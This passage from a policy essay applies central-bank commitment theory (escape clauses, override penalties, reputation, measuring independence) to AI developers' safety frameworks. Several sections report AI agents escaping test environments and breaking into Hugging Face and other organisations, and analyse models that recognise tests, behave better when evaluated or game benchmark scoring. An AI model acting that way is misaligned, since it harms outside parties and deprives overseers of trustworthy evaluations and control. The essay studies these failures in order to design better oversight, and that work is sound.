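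Deferred pay would help with harms that appear slowly. A developer could withhold a third of the head of safety's salary for three years and pay it only if later audits confirmed the original assessments. The money should be in cash, and the developer should not be able to cancel it at will, because that power would give the head of safety a reason to avoid displeasing the chief executive during those three years.

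A clawback makes someone return money they have already received. If it applied whenever a released model caused harm, the head of safety could avoid it by releasing nothing. It should apply to misconduct, such as hiding a bad test result, but not to honest mistakes. It should also treat inventing a danger the same as concealing one.

Dismissal is the most awkward term of the contract, because a performance contract needs a threat of dismissal and an independent head of safety needs protection from it. That protection matters. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats recent firings at OpenAI as evidence against self-policing. One solution is to list the grounds for dismissal in advance, including falsified reports and skipped tests, and to state that holding back a model is never one of them.

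Severance can protect the head of safety from being forced out indirectly. Anthropic's chief financial officer gets 12 months' salary, payments for health coverage and extra shares if the company dismisses him without cause or he leaves for "good reason". For a head of safety, good reason could include losing the power to stop a launch. The payment should be in cash. In Jensen's model, this would raise φ, the cost of changing the terms of delegation, but only slightly, because a year's salary is trivial next to the revenue from a major model. Severance is more useful for helping the head of safety afford to say no to a launch.

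### Who would enforce it

Suppose the head of safety approves Osprey's release under a contract that penalises unsafe releases. The chief executive wanted the launch, so nobody with the power to impose the penalty wants to. McCallum's objection to contracts for central bankers applies here too.

Walsh thinks a threat of dismissal can still be credible if good replacements are available. The government may be glad that the banker gave in, but it can easily appoint someone else, and it is better off if bankers expect it to do so. The argument is less convincing when a chief executive makes the threat, because if the company fired the person who approved Osprey, customers and courts would infer that it considered the launch unsafe.

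His other answer is that institutions are harder to change than policies, especially when a change requires a public announcement or more than a simple majority. A developer could therefore give the contract to a body that doesn't profit from launches. At Anthropic the obvious candidate is the trust, which generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the trust would have to act through those directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the prospectus that lets it dismiss even the chief executive directly. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. To enforce the contract reliably, the trust would need its own explicit authority over the head of safety's pay and dismissal.

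Alternatively, the developer could put the deferred pay in an outside account when the contract begins, with instructions that it cannot change alone. The chief executive then couldn't simply waive the penalty for releasing Osprey. To guard against the secret compensation that Obstfeld and Rogoff warned of, the head of safety would also have to disclose any payments from the company for several years after leaving.

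## Escape clauses and emergency exceptions

Anything that stops a chief executive from waiving a penalty or overruling the head of safety also stops them in an emergency that nobody foresaw. An escape clause is a provision, written in advance, that allows departure from a rule in stated circumstances. Such clauses can make a promise more credible. A government that finds a rigid rule unbearable in a crisis will probably abandon it altogether, and people who expect this have little reason to rely on the rule even in quiet years.

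### A rule for ordinary years

In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), Robert Flood and Peter Isard started from the fact that nobody can write a rule covering every shock in advance. The realistic options are a simple rule, complete discretion, or a mixture in which the policymaker follows the rule in normal times and uses discretion after an extreme shock. They showed that the mixture can beat the other two, but doesn't always.

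The inflation model illustrates the possible gain. As before, λ is 0.5 and the policymaker wants output 2% above its natural level. Suppose nothing disturbs output in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, after firms and workers have agreed wages, a shock raises or lowers it by 6%, with equal probability.

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Discretion every year | 2.10 |
| Zero inflation every year | 1.90 |
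| Zero inflation, with discretion after an extreme shock | 1.63 |
| Society, bound in advance to its best plan | 1.60 |

The exception raises expected inflation. People know that the policymaker will inflate too much when free to choose, so they expect an average of about 0.07% instead of zero. The increase is small because extreme shocks are rare here. The more often the exception applies, the closer the policy comes to ordinary discretion.

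These figures assume that the policymaker keeps inflation at zero in the nine ordinary years. But the policymaker is still tempted to inflate in those years, and if they can decide what counts as extreme, they may use the exception in a mild slump.

### Putting a price on an override

Susanne Lohmann's solution, in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), was to let the government override a conservative central banker, but with a fixed penalty for doing so. The penalty might be public embarrassment or a difficult vote in parliament. The government then overrides the banker only if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

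Take a banker who always delivers zero inflation and a public that expects it. If a shock cuts output by s per cent, an override reduces society's loss by

(2 + s)²/12.

With no shock the gain is 0.33, which is the temptation to break the promise in the one-year model.

| Fall in output | Gain from an override | If an override costs 0.25 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | Override | Leave alone | Leave alone |
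| 1% | 0.75 | Override | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 3% | 2.08 | Override | Override | Leave alone |
| 5% | 4.08 | Override | Override | Override |

If the cost of overriding the banker is 0.25, the government does so even when nothing has gone wrong, so appointing the banker achieves nothing. At a cost of 1, it waits for output to fall by about 1.5%, and at a cost of 3, by 4%. Lohmann showed that the best cost is positive but finite. The government's wish for extra output still affects when it overrides, however. At a cost of 3, it would wait for an 8% rise in output before intervening to cool the economy, because that wish adds to the case for an override in a slump and counts against one in a boom.

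In Jensen's model, the government's penalty for softening the banker's contract rises with the square of the change. The penalty for a slight change is almost zero, so the government always softens the contract a little. The fixed penalty in Lohmann's model deters small departures but still allows large ones, as an emergency provision should.

Lohmann's banker also anticipates the override. If output falls by 6% and the penalty for an override is 3, the government would override the banker and set inflation at 2.67%. The banker can prevent this by allowing inflation of 0.67%, which is just enough to keep the government from wanting to override. A central bank that no government has ever overruled may therefore be strong, or it may concede enough each time to avoid being overruled.

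With such an override, a developer could tolerate a very cautious head of safety, such as the earlier one who counts every harm three times. That head of safety would withhold Merlin even when hospitals urgently needed it to repair their software. On the earlier invented scores, the chief executive would gain 7 points by releasing Merlin in that emergency, 4 by releasing it in an ordinary month and 1 by releasing the dangerous model Osprey. If overruling the head of safety carried a 5-point penalty for the chief executive, only the emergency release would go ahead. If a rival's announcement doubled the temptation to launch, the chief executive's gain from releasing Osprey would rise only to 4, so the penalty would still block it. The drawback is that Merlin would stay unreleased in the ordinary month, although it was worth releasing.

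### When the exit causes the crisis

Maurice Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997) warns about governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue, at a cost, in an emergency. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to make up for more expensive imports. Higher wages make the country's goods uncompetitive and raise unemployment, until devaluing is worth the cost. The same government might have held the rate if everyone had expected it to.

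The inflation example can produce the same trap. Suppose an override costs the government 3, and everyone foresees a 3% fall in output before agreeing wages. If people expect zero inflation, an override would gain the government only 2.08, so it does not override. If they expect an override, they build 2.5% inflation into wages, and zero inflation would then cut output by 5.5%. An override now gains the government 4.69, so it overrides, and inflation is 2.5% as expected. Output still falls by 3%, so the escape clause has only added inflation. A cost above 4.69 would prevent this outcome, but it would also prevent an override in some real emergencies.

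At an AI developer, the expectations that matter may be those of its own engineers. Suppose that claiming an exception to its safety framework would do Kestrel 10 units of harm through embarrassment. If the safeguards team expects the company to follow the framework, it finishes the safeguards. Complying then delays the launch by a week, which does 2 units of harm, so the company complies. If the team expects an exception, it works on something else, and on launch day complying would mean a four-month delay and 15 units of harm. The company then claims the exception and can truthfully say that it had no acceptable alternative.

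### How suspensions worked in practice

Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold backing. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, notes that Robert Peel, the prime minister responsible for the act, recognised that a crisis might require discretion. Parliament still put no escape clause in the act.

Panics followed in 1847, 1857 and 1866. Each time, ministers wrote to the Bank inviting it to exceed the limit if necessary, and promised to ask Parliament to protect it from the legal consequences. The 1847 letter also asked the Bank to charge at least 8% on its loans and to hand any extra profit to the state, so that the Bank would not profit from the exception.

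In 1847 and 1866 the letter alone calmed the panic. People had been hoarding banknotes for fear that the Bank would soon be unable to issue more, and they stopped once they knew it could. Fischer describes the Bank as exceeding the limit in several crises, though the usual account is that it did so only in 1857. The prospect of suspending the rule calmed these panics because people feared the rule itself. In Obstfeld's case, people fear that the government will break the rule, so a visible escape clause makes matters worse.

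In *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret the gold standard as a rule with an escape clause. They argue that governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price, except during a well-understood emergency such as a major war, and to return to the old price afterwards. Britain suspended the exchange in 1797 and resumed it at the old price in 1821, and the United States did the same between the Civil War and 1879. Returning to the old price usually meant a painful fall in prices across the economy, so governments' willingness to do it is good evidence that they took the obligation seriously. It also helped them borrow in the next war.

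Fischer is less impressed. He says countries left and rejoined the gold standard by discretion, and that the supposed "rules of the game" for managing it were vague. He cites Arthur Bloomfield's study of eleven countries between 1880 and 1914, which found that central banks usually broke one of these rules. But he too thinks the gold standard was closer to a regime of rules than the monetary system of the 1980s was, because everyone knew the gold price the central bank had to maintain. The two views are compatible if central banks improvised from day to day while the price stayed fixed. A safety framework has nothing as simple as a gold price to return to, which makes it harder to tell when a developer has ended an exception.

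Modern laws set out the limits of override powers more fully. New Zealand's 1989 act allowed the government to give the Reserve Bank a different economic objective for up to twelve months at a time, by a published order that it had to put before Parliament. Under Britain's Bank of England Act of 1998, the Treasury can direct monetary policy only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve, and after three months even if they do. Neither government has used its power. This doesn't show that the powers have had no effect, since in Lohmann's model a central bank may adjust its policy to avoid an override.

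### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The best-known escape clause in AI is in OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. If a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI reserves the right to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", subject to the conditions described earlier. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published the framework.

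The clause appears to have remained in place through 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. That document has no exception for rivals, but it leaves the Preparedness Framework in use. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since.

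Five questions help to judge an escape clause: who verifies that the trigger has occurred, whether the developer can bring it about, what penalty follows from using the clause, whether its use becomes public, and when the exception lapses.

OpenAI verifies the trigger itself. It promises to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted without comparable safeguards, but does not require any outsider to agree. Karnofsky's doubt about whether a developer can know its competitors' safeguards applies here too. A rival may appear to have no defences because it keeps them secret from attackers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. If developers adopted such standards, they would at least share a definition of "comparable".

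If OpenAI announces an early launch, a rival may rush out a model with unfinished safeguards, which could then justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI. In the two-developer race, a known policy of matching the rival's safeguards can also deter the rival from loosening them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the rival expects OpenAI to keep its safeguards in place as long as the rival does.

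To use the clause, OpenAI must make a public admission and share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival. That could be embarrassing, but the embarrassment may matter little compared with the revenue from a major model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could in principle weaken its safeguards until they stop only 41%, if it judged that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk on the grounds that attackers would simply use the rival's model. This argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable than the rival's. It also lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard for the others.

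Use of the clause becomes public, but OpenAI sets no deadline for the announcement. It also sets no end date for the exception and does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. An exception that was reasonable at the start could still be in force a year later without anyone deciding to keep it.

The legal framework provides a partial check. California requires OpenAI to follow it, and it bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, whatever rivals do. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It can also amend the framework and has 30 days to publish material changes and its reasons, by which time a rushed launch could be over.

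OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, using public evidence about their safeguards. The conditions on the escape clause do not apply to this step. The group could conclude, without anyone declaring an exception, that OpenAI's model adds little risk because a rival's has already made an attack easy. Comparing a new risk with existing ones is sensible, but it may have the same result as using the clause, with less publicity.

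### A halt with no exceptions

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards makes no exception for safety research or anything else.

That became a problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet the stricter security controls it was introducing. Three months earlier, it had said that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had treated Astra this way, the text would seem to have required a complete halt until the new standards existed.

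OpenAI could reply that specifying the controls satisfied the rule. It also accepted substantial disruption. On 18 August it reported that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that it had stopped some of its other training for two weeks. It was moving safety and alignment work first, and a complete halt would have stopped that work too, so the partial halt may have been the better decision. But OpenAI itself interpreted the rule, wrote the controls that would satisfy it and judged whether it had met them. A written exception for safety research, with everything else stopped until an outsider had checked the controls, would have left less to interpretation.

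By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would initially get its advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI did not invoke the clause on rivals. Such limited access can make an exception unnecessary. In the hospital emergency, a developer could give Merlin only to the security teams repairing the software and still comply with a rule against general release.

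### When the exception becomes the rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain an escape clause much like OpenAI's. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

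The clause didn't save the policy. It assumed that a less careful developer would already have reached the threshold or would soon reach it, and that Anthropic would therefore add little to the risk, so it was of limited use to a company that might get there first. Version 3.0 made the weaker safeguards the default, so Anthropic can now proceed without the stricter ones and no longer needs to verify that a rival has been careless, announce an exception or end one.

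| Provision | Who verifies the trigger | Can its user help cause it? | Cost of use | Published? | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to the Bank of England | Ministers | Yes, by lending carelessly beforehand | High interest rate, with extra profit going to the state | Yes | No date fixed in advance |
| New Zealand's override | The government | Yes, through its other policies | Political | Yes | After 12 months, unless renewed |
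| Britain's override | The Treasury, then Parliament | Yes, through its other policies | Political, including a vote | Yes | After 28 days, or three months with Parliament's approval |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | OpenAI | Yes, by racing | A public admission | Yes, with no deadline | Never |
| OpenAI's review of baseline risk | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes, by racing | None | Not necessarily | No separate exception to end |

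The missing end date would be the easiest gap for OpenAI to close. An exception could cover one model and expire after 90 days unless the company made and announced a new decision to extend it. OpenAI could also adopt the condition in the 1847 letter and give up any extra profit it made from launching under the exception. That profit would be hard to calculate, but giving up even a rough estimate of it would reduce the incentive to declare an emergency for commercial gain.

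## Why reputation needs results that outsiders can see

If a developer claims exceptions to its promises too freely, people may stop believing them. If it feared that enough, it would keep its promises without any independent authority. Economists have worked out when the fear of losing trust is strong enough to restrain a central bank, and it depends heavily on how well the public can see what the bank has done.

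### Trust as a deterrent

In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, the public distrusts the policymaker for a year after a broken promise. In the running example, the prospect of that year is enough to deter the policymaker from breaking a promise of zero inflation if they weigh next year's losses at least two-thirds as heavily as this year's.

A less patient policymaker can still keep a weaker promise. If q, the weight on next year's losses, is below two-thirds, the lowest inflation that the policymaker can credibly promise in the example is, in per cent,

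(1 − 1.5q)/(1 + 1.5q).

This comes to 0.14% when q is 0.5 and to 1%, the same as under discretion, when q is zero. Allowing a little inflation helps because it shrinks the temptation faster than the punishment. A developer in the same position might credibly promise to delay a risky model for a month but not for a year.

In this model, workers punish the policymaker unintentionally, by forecasting inflation and protecting their own wages. Punishing an AI developer requires a greater sacrifice, because a customer who leaves may give up the best model and an engineer who resigns may give up valuable shares.

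Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, adds that the theory doesn't determine how long distrust will last. People might forgive a breach after one year or after ten, and either expectation can sustain itself. If they forgave it at once, there would be no deterrent. He therefore thought it premature to conclude that reputation makes legal constraints unnecessary.

### Judging character from conduct

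In Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), the public doesn't know whether the government is committed to never inflating or would like to inflate but may be hiding it. People start with a guess and revise it each year after seeing that year's inflation. Barro's *Reputation and monetary policy* defines reputation as the probability, as judged by an outside observer, that the policymaker is the committed kind.

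Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new government is committed, and expect an uncommitted one to hold inflation at zero half the time. After a year without inflation, the probability rises to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

A second such year raises it to 50%. A single year of deliberate inflation reduces it to zero, so an uncommitted government has a strong reason to behave well at first. Rogoff explains that in Barro's version, neither kind of government inflates early in a long term of office. The uncommitted kind may start later, and certainly inflates in its final period, when it has no reputation left to protect. A good early record is therefore weak evidence of how a developer will behave when much more is at stake. If its leaders believed that one launch would settle the race with their rivals, they might treat that launch as the final period.

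The public's doubts also hurt a government that is committed to low inflation. Backus and Driffill use these doubts to explain why an attempt to reduce inflation may cause a recession, since wages still allow for the inflation that people expect. John Vickers showed that a government that truly dislikes inflation can sometimes prove it by letting prices fall, because an uncommitted government may find this too painful to imitate.

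### When outsiders cannot tell cheating from bad luck

These models assume that people can see whether the policymaker kept the promise. *Monetary policy games and the role of private information* (Canzoneri, 1985) drops that assumption. In its model, the central bank has to forecast how much money people will want to hold, and a wrong forecast moves inflation away from what the bank intended. The public sees inflation but not the forecast, so a bank that inflated on purpose could blame a forecasting error.

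The public can set a limit on inflation and withdraw its trust whenever inflation exceeds it. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the limit is 1.65%. An honest bank aiming for zero breaches the limit in about 5% of years. A bank that secretly aims for 0.67%, the most tempting rate in the example, breaches it in about 16%. If each breach brings one year of distrust, a loss of 0.50, cheating gains the bank 0.33 and raises its expected punishment by only about 0.06. To deter cheating, the public needs a longer or harsher punishment, which honest banks will sometimes suffer too.

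In Canzoneri's equilibrium, the bank never cheats and everyone knows it, but people must still punish it for bad luck or it would start to cheat. Rogoff finds this behaviour implausible, but it is still hard for outsiders to tell cheating from bad luck. When an AI developer relaxes a test and says the test measured the wrong thing, most of the evidence is inside the company. Always forgiving such changes invites abuse, while never forgiving them discourages developers from correcting errors.

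The policymaker may also prefer to keep the public uninformed. Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer argued that a central bank might deliberately choose imprecise methods of controlling money, so that it could surprise people when that was most useful. A developer likewise has some choice about which records it keeps and publishes.

### How much discretion to allow

If a central bank knows things that the public does not, a rigid rule prevents it from using that knowledge, while complete freedom lets it give in to the temptation to inflate and claim that its private information justified the decision. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that the best compromise is for the legislature to cap inflation and let the bank do as it likes below the cap. The stronger the temptation relative to the value of the bank's private information, the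 lower the cap should be. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

The three economists found that a fixed cap does better than a contract that tightens after a year of high inflation. Part of Kehoe's explanation, reported in *The Veil of Discretion* (Clement, 2004), is that the bank and society are not competing for resources, so society gains nothing directly by restricting the bank further. That result depends on the model, however. McCallum objected that people in the model do not look ahead, and Kehoe replied that adding this would complicate the mathematics without changing the results. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara later used a model with forward-looking people in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*. They found that a target that depends on past events can do as well as the best possible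 arrangement, and that the bank does not permanently lose its discretion.

Kehoe meant the paper as an argument against discretion. He, Rogoff and McCallum all doubted that the Federal Reserve knew much about the economy that others did not, and Kehoe argued that the case for discretion fails without such knowledge. An AI developer does have private information, since it holds the model, the full test results and the records of how people use it. This strengthens the case for leaving the developer some discretion, but it also makes it easier for the developer to hide a loosening.

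A cap works only if outsiders can measure what it limits. A developer could agree not to offer a model above the High threshold to more than 1,000 users until an independent reviewer had checked its safeguards. Below that number it would use its own judgement. The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, but an auditor can count them. For extreme events, Kehoe suggested letting the central bank exceed its cap if it explained itself to Congress or if its committee agreed unanimously. Either condition could apply to a developer too.

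### What a harmless record proves

Inflation figures appear every month, but the worst AI accidents may be extremely rare. Suppose that careless practice carries a 1% chance of disaster each year and careful practice 0.1%, and that outsiders initially think a developer is equally likely to follow either. A year without disaster has a probability of 0.999 under careful practice and 0.99 under careless practice. After n harmless years, the odds that the developer is careful are

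(0.999/0.99)ⁿ to 1.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, outsiders would need

n = ln 20/ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.9957/0.00905 ≈ 331 years.

Ten harmless years raise the odds only to about 1.09 to 1. By comparison, if one central banker aimed for zero inflation and another for 1%, with the same forecast errors as before, about six years of inflation figures would typically bring the odds to 20 to 1.

The 331-year figure also holds only if the risk never changes, although developers replace their models every few months. Twelve companies with identical practices could build up the same record in about 28 years, but that record would be for the group as a whole, and one careless company might go unnoticed.

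Near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing harm, are more common than harmful accidents and could reveal carelessness sooner. The next table assumes that a careless developer has at least one near miss in 30% of years and a careful developer in 10%. It also assumes that the careful developer reports every near miss.

| What outsiders watch for | Chance of seeing it each year if careless | Chance if careful | Clean years needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
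|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 1% | 0.1% | 331 |
| Near misses, all reported | 30% | 10% | 12 |
| Near misses, if a careless developer reveals them in half of the years they occur | 15% | 10% | 52 |
| Near misses, if it reveals them in a third of those years | 10% | 10% | No number is enough |

If a careless developer reports even less than a careful one, a clean record becomes evidence against a developer. A developer who looks hard for near misses will also find more of them. Incident counts are therefore useful only when outsiders can check what a developer has left out.

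### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 shows how long such information can take to emerge. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, so an authority that reviewed only public launches would not have examined it.

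Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI published its first statement five days later. OpenAI had been investigating on its own, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that it discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face then published a technical account of what the agents had done on its systems, which Fortune (2026) treated as confirmation of OpenAI's claim that the agents had meant no harm. Hugging Face could check part of OpenAI's account because it had its own records.

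The earlier warnings took longer to become public. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Outsiders therefore learned of it more than three months after it began, and only because OpenAI disclosed it.

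OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate. Their 91-page analysis differed from early accounts, which said the agents had been looking for the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. But OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes most of the weeks in which OpenAI had overlooked the warnings, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of its most embarrassing failure.

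OpenAI's candour about those warnings makes its reputation harder to judge. The failure to act on them is evidence of carelessness, but a company determined to protect its image could have published less. If customers and regulators react only to the incident, the next developer will learn to keep quiet. Customers and regulators would do better to punish late or incomplete reporting more heavily than the incident.

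Anthropic reported in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, and OpenAI said in September that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Companies that report more incidents than their rivals may be less careful, or they may just look harder for incidents and publish more of them.

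### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation scores arrive much more often than accidents, which can make them a better basis for trust, but they lose much of their value if a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better in the test.

A safe model might do something dangerous in 1% of ordinary tasks of a certain kind, and an unsafe one in 20%. If neither can recognise tests, 50 test tasks without a problem are about 42,000 times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. If the unsafe model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves safely in those, its failure rate in tests falls to 2%, and the same clean result is only 1.7 times as likely with the safe model. If it recognises 95% of tests, both models fail 1% of them, and no number of tests can distinguish the two.

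A model that recognises a test can also inflate its score by finding the answers or exploiting the scoring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a cybersecurity benchmark. Testers therefore can't assume that a score is either an upper or a lower limit on the model's ability.

Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary use, but better models may detect smaller differences. Testers can also examine records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. But the developer holds those records, so outsiders again have to trust the developer or someone it gives access to.

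### What a delay reveals

A delay is harder to fake than a reassuring score, because holding back a finished model usually costs money. Vickers' committed government proves itself in a similar way, by accepting a painful fall in prices. CBS News reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

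Outsiders still can't easily tell how much OpenAI gave up by delaying, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and customers might have complained. The *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the decision, which suggests that outsiders cannot count on hearing of every delay. If outsiders rewarded delays generously, a developer could announce an unrealistic launch date and later win praise for postponing the launch.

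A developer's record of costly delays could help it in an emergency. Barro and Gordon described a policymaker who sometimes accepts painfully low inflation in ordinary times to keep the public's trust. Because people then expect low inflation on average, the policymaker can use surprise inflation in a war, when it is most valuable. Likewise, a developer that had often held back profitable models would be more convincing if it said that hospitals urgently needed Merlin to repair their software.

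### Financial stability, where success is also invisible

Central banks also try to prevent financial crises, often by regulating banks, and this job resembles AI safety more closely than controlling inflation does. In his speech *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (2026) says that no single numerical target can capture this task and that success comes "when nothing happens". Governments want a stable financial system but may be tempted to lower standards so that banks lend more.

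Bailey thinks this makes the independence of financial regulators weaker than that of officials who set interest rates. Interest rates affect everyone in a general way, but rules about bank capital affect particular firms, which lobby against them. These firms lobby harder as the last crisis recedes, even though quiet years are the best time to strengthen defences. After Bailey once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning about complacency, someone politely suggested that it was time to stop quoting Minsky.

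Bailey returned to the problem in September in *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), where he said that governments tend to "undercook financial stability" when no crisis is near. He also said that some critics think central banks are too close to financial firms, while the firms complain of too much regulation. An AI safety authority should expect the same, and complaints from both sides would not prove that it had found the right balance. Ten quiet years would probably also weaken its political support far more than the odds of 1.09 to 1 justify.

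Bailey proposes defining both jobs as protecting the value of money. For financial stability, this would mean ensuring a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. He leaves open whether that covers everything a financial system must do. His remedy is hard to copy in AI safety because there is no comparable single thing to protect.

Stress tests are easier to copy. A regulator invents a severe recession and works out what each bank would lose. Suppose a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, equals 12% of its loans. If the recession would cost it 6%, leaving 6%, and the pass mark is 7%, the bank has to raise the missing 1% now. In 2009, American regulators tested 19 large banks, published the result for each and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The public could judge how well the banks would withstand losses without waiting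 for another crisis.

The tests can also miss the risk that causes a bank to fail. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed a European stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it in October. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia could not get enough short-term funding. Capital at least protects a bank against many kinds of loss. An AI developer has no equivalent safeguard. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, for example, does not stop an agent from escaping its test environment.

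A stress test for AI could examine the company's response as well as the model. For example, an authority could leave a hidden route out of an isolated test environment, with only harmless dummy systems behind it, and time how long staff took to notice an agent using it and shut the agent down. A model might recognise the test and not use the route, so the authority would sometimes have to run a scripted intruder instead. The developer should not know the date or choose the scenario. Publishing the time to detection every quarter would give outsiders a figure to follow, and a developer that took weeks to respond could not excuse the delay by citing its record of causing no harm.

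## How central bank independence is measured, and whether it lowers inflation

The case for copying central banks assumes that their independence works. To test whether it lowers inflation, economists needed a way to measure independence. They distinguish legal independence, which is set out in statutes and charters, from practical independence, which they judge by conduct, such as how often a government replaces the head of the bank or gets the interest rates it wants. They measured legal independence first because laws are easier to compare across countries.

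### Scoring the law

Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini published the first composite index of central bank independence in 1991, covering 18 advanced economies. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) lists the index's 15 criteria. Eight concern political independence. For example, a bank gets a point if its governor serves more than five years, if no government representative has to sit on its board, or if it can set policy without the government's approval. The other seven concern economic independence, such as whether the bank sets its own interest rate and whether its loans to the government are temporary and limited in amount. A bank that plays no part in supervising other banks gets two points instead of one, so the maximum score is 16.

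Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) soon introduced a finer scale in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They scored the laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 items, each from 0 to 1. For example, on dismissal, a bank scores 0 if the executive can remove the governor unconditionally, 0.83 if the law allows removal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 1 if the law has no provision for dismissal.

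For example, West Germany's Bundesbank received four scores for the rules governing its head: 1 because the term of office was long, 0.75 because several bodies shared the appointment, 1 because the law had no provision on dismissal, and 0 because nothing barred the head from holding another government post. The average is 0.69. The other groups of rules are scored in a similar way, although some items count for more than others.

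| Group of items | Weight | Bundesbank's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment, term and dismissal of the head | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.138 |
| Who makes policy and who wins a dispute | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.100 |
| Priority of price stability among the bank's objectives | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.307 |

The unrounded contributions add up to just under 0.695, which Cukierman and colleagues report as 0.69. This was the highest score of the 1980s, when the United States scored 0.48 and Norway 0.17.

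Some of these choices are debatable. A law that doesn't mention dismissal may protect a governor less than one that lists the permitted grounds, and the three economists warn that "power politics" can fill such gaps. The third group measures how cautious the bank's mandate is, in Rogoff's sense, rather than how free the bank is. Limits on lending make up half of the total, but they are closer to entrenchment than to delegation because they forbid a transaction no matter who runs the bank. Romelli adds that the two indices share only nine characteristics.

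### Counting governors

Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, the average governor lasted about one year. Cases like this led Cukierman and colleagues to add a practical measure, the average number of changes of governor per year. They reasoned that a government that replaces governors often can choose compliant ones, and that a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to plan beyond it. They put the threshold at which turnover becomes a danger between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, or one every four to five years.

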